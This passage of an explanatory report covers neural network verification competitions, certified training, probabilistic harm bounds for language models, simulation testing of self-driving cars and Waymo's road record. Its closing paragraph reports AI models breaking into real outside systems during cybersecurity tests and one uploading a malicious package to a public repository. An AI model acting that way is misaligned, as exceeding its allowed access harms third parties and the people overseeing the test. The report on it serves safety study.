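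Memory also limits the size of the network that can be verified. To bound a layer of 100,000 neurons in terms of 150,528 inputs, a verifier may need 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. The GPUs in the competition had at most 24 gigabytes. Verifiers can use less memory by processing the neurons in batches, which takes longer, or by using the fact that many neurons depend on only part of the image. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the work among several GPUs, which makes more memory available but does not reduce the number of cases.

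### The price of training for verifiability

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, the training procedure computes bounds on the outputs for a range of inputs around each example, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. Using only this penalty gives networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate, so a common method, MTL-IBP, mixes it with the error on inputs found by an attack:

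loss = (1 − w) × (error under attack) + w × (error allowed by the interval bounds),

where the weight w is between 0 and 1.

This kind of training still reduces accuracy a lot. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust.

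| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Ordinary training gives well over 90 per cent standard accuracy on these images. A developer who wants proofs for changes of 8/255 has to accept a network that misclassifies more than two in five unaltered images, and gets a proof for only about a third of all the images.

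Because of the timeouts, some networks cannot be compared for robustness. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, but if every property that timed out were true, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the ordinary one 72.62 per cent. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. Across six such networks, including two for another image set, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. Those failures alone took about 35 days of computing.

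### Wrong answers and rounding

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In 2024, α,β-CROWN's developers found that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on vision transformers. In a note that Brix and colleagues published, Marabou's developers explained that the tool passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected.

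Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. Agate gave 955, many of them because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck gave none.

The winner's mistake came on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team designed to expose false proofs. For some specifications, the team planted counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find, so a tool that fails to find one may wrongly report a proof. α,β-CROWN decided 59 of the 60 tasks correctly but scored below Vibecheck, which decided 53 and made no mistakes.

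Most benchmarks lack known answers, so the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This makes one result on the vision transformers hard to trust. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark excludes images on which a strong attack had succeeded, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. On a benchmark built from logic puzzles, ACT proved only 1 of the 50 true properties, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its vision transformer result seems more likely to come from a bug than a breakthrough, but it received full marks under the competition's rules.

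Rounding can also make a correct proof misleading. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent the intermediate sum exactly, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so a network can satisfy a specification in exact arithmetic but violate it on the device that runs the network.

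Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to be within the specified range, with no tolerance. If the output misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise another tool for reporting a proof.

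Proof certificates would reduce the need to trust the verifier. To show that y = a + b cannot reach 3 when a and b are at most 1, a verifier could record the instruction "add the two upper limits". A small checking program would then add them, get 2 and confirm the contradiction. For a network, the certificate has to list every split and a similar contradiction for each resulting case, so it can become very long. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

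### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers only what the specification states. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use.

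Properties of language are even harder to specify. The safeNLP benchmark covers filters that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generate variants of each sentence with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases. A language model converts each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the specification applies to the smallest box that contains all these lists. The verifier then checks whether a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

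Most points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, so a proof may not cover the wording that a real user chooses. The proofs also leave out the language model that produces the numbers. Of the 1,080 specifications, 418 hold and 662 do not.

Another approach puts a generator network in front of the classifier and verifies the two together. One benchmark does this for slanted handwritten digits, and six tools decided all 72 of its tasks. This covers more realistic changes than altering each pixel independently, but the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it may leave out some kinds of slant.

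### Controllers in a feedback loop

To prove that a network steering a vehicle will keep it on the road, a verifier has to account for how each command moves the vehicle and how that movement changes the network's next input. Proving only that each steering command is within a safe range does not rule out the vehicle leaving the road.

Suppose a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane is x, and at each step the controller moves it by −0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step, and within about 0.001 of the centre after ten. A simple interval calculation treats the position and the correction as independent, so it adds the range −1 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the calculated range extends to about 58 on either side, even though the controller is bringing the vehicle to the centre. Tools such as CORA avoid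 much of this error by using shapes that record how the quantities depend on each other. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, has a category for neural network controllers in feedback loops like this one.

A verifier can also prove a property of a single step that guarantees safety for any number of steps. If every state in a safe region leads to a state in the same region, a system that starts there never leaves. Developers can train a second network to describe such a region and then verify the condition. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 12 tasks of this kind on a benchmark with two to six state variables.

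These guarantees depend on a description of the physical system. For a related benchmark, the designers replaced the equations of a flying quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which made verification easier. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. These proofs apply to the approximation, and extending them to a real quadrotor would require a bound on how far its behavior differs from the approximation, including the effects of wind and worn motors.

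### Language models

Direct verification of language models has covered much smaller models and weaker properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The property being verified is that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under small numerical changes to its input. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, too many to bound each one closely, so the method closely bounds only the leading candidates and uses a looser bound for the rest.

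The method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. It multiplies one of its error terms by a safety factor of 2, and sampling found no false certificates at that setting. A factor of 1.5 had certified 54 per cent, but not all of those results were sound. Because the factor was chosen by sampling, the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary proof. The property also does not cover whether the model's answer is true or harmless.

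Probabilistic methods can handle larger models and whole answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The paper tests models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A separate judge, which can be a word list, a classifier or a person, decides what counts as harmful.

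The standard approach is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If none of n answers is harmful, then with 95 per cent confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

Twelve harmless answers in a row give an upper limit of 26 per cent on the rate of harmful answers. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless answers in a row. The lower limit stays at zero as long as sampling finds no harmful answers.

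Nazeri and colleagues raise the lower limit by searching the tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token has probability 0.01 and the next 0.2, the pair has probability 0.002. Once the judge finds a partial answer harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far cannot exceed p, even if the search misses many others. To find harmful branches sooner, the search favours branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful answers.

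With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in the reported experiments, while the tree search usually found some. For one prompt, the search proved that the 3-billion-parameter model's probability of harm was at least 1.34 in a million. The upper limit from sampling was 10 per cent, about 75,000 times higher. The lower limit is certain, given the judge's decisions, but it can only show that a model is unsafe. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs the upper limit, which holds only with statistical confidence and covers a single prompt.

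### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want formal guarantees for much more than small networks. Singh and Chawla (2025) make the general case in *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed three-part plan. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The main attraction is that a proof would rule out rare failures that tests can miss.

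Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Proving that an AI system will not help to cause an epidemic, for instance, would require detailed measurements of the current state of the world and a model of human biology and behaviour far more accurate than any that exists. Dickson doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier soon.

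Defenders can reply that the world model can allow for a wide range of possible outcomes instead of predicting everything, and that the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm without ruling it out. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using simplified models with safety margins. This reply works best where the physics is well understood. For an epidemic, a model cautious enough to cover every plausible outcome might not allow the system to do anything useful.

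Vibecheck is some evidence against Dickson's doubts about help from AI, since a coding agent produced it in two months and it outperformed verifiers that had been developed for years. But Vibecheck checks networks against specifications that people have already written. Even for the aircraft networks, which have only five physical inputs, nearly all the counterexamples that Reluplex found pointed to a mistake in the specification. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of inputs, and its developers would first have to define harm precisely enough for a verifier to check.

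## Testing driving systems in simulation

A proof that a self-driving car will never crash would have to cover everyone else on the road as well as the car, and nobody has a usable specification of how people drive. Developers therefore estimate how often the car fails. Counting failures on real roads takes too long because the most serious ones are so rare.

### Why road miles are too slow

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long it would take. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a fixed probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that F is below the human rate, n must be so large that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without a death:

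n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate is 20 per cent lower, a test with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Less serious events provide evidence sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches their rate.

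### One simulated test, step by step

Developers can stage a rare situation in a simulator as often as they like. The metamorphic weather tests described earlier compare steering angles for individual images, but in a simulator the car's decisions also affect what happens next.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim et al., 2020) describes a scenario in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three parameters vary: the pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The researchers wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and the probabilities of their parameters.

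*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of scenario, from least to most specific: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, and an abstract one puts that description in a formal language. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, and it is the only kind that can be run.

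The simulator was LGSVL, an open-source program similar to the better-known CARLA. It contained a detailed copy of a real test site in California, made from laser scans and photographs. The driving software was Apollo 3.5, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. At each step, LGSVL produced artificial sensor data, Apollo responded with steering, throttle and brake commands, and LGSVL moved the car and the pedestrian accordingly.

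The test also needs a safety measure. Fremont and colleagues required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and scored each run by its margin:

ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5 metres.

A negative score, ρ, means the run was unsafe. In one run, the pedestrian set off after 10.54 seconds, walked 4.5 metres and hesitated for 2.67 seconds. The car came within 2.23 metres of the pedestrian, so ρ was −0.27.

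A tool called VerifAI then chose the parameters at random, ran the simulations and recorded the scores. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 runs were unsafe. VerifAI can also use the scores to guide the search. If a delay of 9 seconds leaves a margin of 3 metres and a delay of 10 seconds leaves half a metre, it can try more values near 10. This does not always work, because the margin may not change smoothly. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the parameters and the unsafe runs.

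The researchers chose the ranges and made every value in them equally likely, whereas real pedestrians rarely stop in front of a turning car. The 2 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often Apollo would endanger a pedestrian. To estimate a crash rate, the tester also needs to know how often each situation occurs.

### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

The simplest method is to simulate ordinary traffic and count crashes. If a crash has probability p in each run, the estimate of p after n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs when p is one in a million.

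Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash).

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, one in ten of these cut-ins causes a crash, and there are no other crashes. The true crash rate is then one in a million trips. The tester makes the cut-in happen in half of 2,000 runs, which produces about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million. These 2,000 runs give about the same precision as 100 million ordinary runs.

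Real traffic is harder to handle because a single run contains hundreds of decisions by other drivers, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the test made each of 250 decisions slightly more or less likely, with ratios of 0.9 or 1.1, the weights could range from a few trillionths to about 20 billion, and a handful of runs would dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), simulated drivers behave as in recordings of real traffic, except that a neural network occasionally makes one do something dangerous. The network learns when to intervene and how likely the dangerous move should be, to make the crash estimate as precise as possible.

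Training such a network is difficult because most moments of driving involve no danger, and the network learns nothing from them. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

In ordinary traffic on a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million tests of 400 metres each. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but 91,000 with the trained network, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the method needed about 940 times fewer tests. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and needed 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary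 traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

The correction works only if the test can produce every kind of crash that ordinary traffic can. If the test almost never produces rear-end collisions, for instance, the estimate will usually be too low and will look more precise than it is. Feng and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they trained the network on data from its own changing behaviour. The test underestimated the crash rate, so they collected the data with a fixed policy instead.

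### A 2026 test of open-source driving software

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a test that an outside body could run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the method modifies the behaviour of one selected vehicle while the others drive naturally. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan.

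The researchers first checked the simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, or once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a system this unsafe, because about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce a hundred crashes. The method becomes valuable as a system approaches human performance, when ordinary simulation would need about 33 million miles to reach the same precision.

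The simulation also exposed faults in Autoware. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In other runs, where Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path.

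Liu and colleagues also ran fixed scenarios for 14 basic skills, such as following a car or turning left across traffic. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It stopped correctly for pedestrians at a marked crossing, but when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, 79 per cent of the tests ended in a collision.

None of these results cover crashes caused by perception errors, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of nearby road users instead of making it detect them with cameras and laser sensors. A system that fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain could pass such a test.

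### From the simulator to the track

Fremont and colleagues measured how well simulated results carry over to real driving. They repeated seven of their simulated runs at the real test site, using a Lincoln car running Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two runs had been unsafe in simulation, three safe but close to unsafe cases, and two clearly safe.

| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
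|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44 and 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal | 4.05 m | 7.20 and 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73 and 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85 and 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36 and 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 track runs based on simulated failures, 5 were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on simulated passes, 14 were safe. The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases, since only about 2 per cent of random simulated runs were unsafe. But there were only two failure cases, both from the same junction, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how often simulated failures recur on the track in general.

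The exact distances matched poorly. In one marginal case, the car stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Part of the difference came from the track equipment, which required someone to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. When the researchers put the timings recorded on the track into the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope properly. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

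They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and driving on. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, a kind of fault that a test using true positions cannot reveal.

Newer evidence is less precise. Liu and colleagues used Autoware to drive a real car around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles and saw several kinds of crash, as they had in simulation. However, they did not report a crash rate for the track, and they again supplied the true positions.

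### Real hardware and learned simulators

Timing can also differ between a simulation and a real car. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's own computer runs the driving software while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and receives the commands. The test can reveal, for example, that the computer sometimes sends a brake command 0.2 seconds late under heavy load. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 2.7 metres in that time. These tests are slower than pure simulation because they have to run in real time, and each one occupies a physical computer.

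Driving a real car among virtual vehicles includes the real brakes, tyres and road surface in the test. Liu and colleagues' platform can also draw the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images. This would test perception, although the drawn vehicles may not look quite like real ones.

Learned simulators aim to make sensor data more realistic by generating it with a neural network trained on recordings, instead of drawing scenes from hand-built models. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced a simulator of this kind, called a world model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and produces camera and laser data. Developers can use it to create events that their cars have never encountered, but they have no recordings of those events to check the results against. Liu and colleagues see promise in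 world models but say that reproducing human driving over long periods is still difficult.

UN Regulation 157, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road. Manufacturers must show which situations the simulator is valid for and how its results compare with physical tests. Fremont and colleagues' experiment made such a comparison on a small scale. Its results suggest that a simulator can predict whether a case is dangerous even if it doesn't predict distances accurately.

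### Waymo's record on the road

Driving on real roads provides the final check on testing in simulation. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, the cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

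In its comparison with human drivers, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The figure for serious injuries does not use the correction.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police. In Austin, however, the rate was higher than for human drivers. The study does not contradict Waymo's figures, because it covers an earlier period and includes less serious crashes.

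Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its most visible problems in 2026 occurred. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, citing three that had separately entered closed construction zones and another that had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

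Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its cars, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

A simulation that counts only crashes would miss faults like these. To find them, a simulation would also need to include closed lanes and police officers. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that divides driving scenarios into six layers, one of which covers temporary changes to the road, but their own tests varied only the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles.

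### When the software keeps changing

Waymo has now driven close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but its record does not meet the calculation's assumptions. Besides requiring that no one die, the calculation assumes that every mile has the same probability of failure. Waymo changed its software and expanded to new areas over those miles, so its record is an average over many versions of the system.

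If ten software versions had each driven a tenth of the total, the newest would have about 27 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles alone would only show that its death rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate in the calculation. Miles driven by earlier versions are still relevant if an update changes little, but someone has to show that the update has not introduced a new fault.

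Developers can rerun a stored set of simulated scenarios on each new version of a driving system and look for any that the previous version passed and the new one fails. This is one of the best uses of simulation, because an error in the simulator often affects both versions in a similar way. These tests can still miss faults in situations that the set does not contain.

Evidence from before the road tests also matters. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the calculation argues that nobody would release a car without some prior reason to think it safe. On this view, it is better to ask how much safe driving adds to that earlier confidence. Strong claims are still hard to prove, and the answer depends heavily on the quality of the earlier evidence.

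### Simulated environments for AI agents

Developers also use artificial environments to test AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The environment may contain invented companies, files and passwords, so that harmful actions hurt no one. Unlike a simulated car, which cannot leave its simulator, an agent can reach real systems unless the network settings prevent it, because it sends the same commands to a fake server as to a real one.

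Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.
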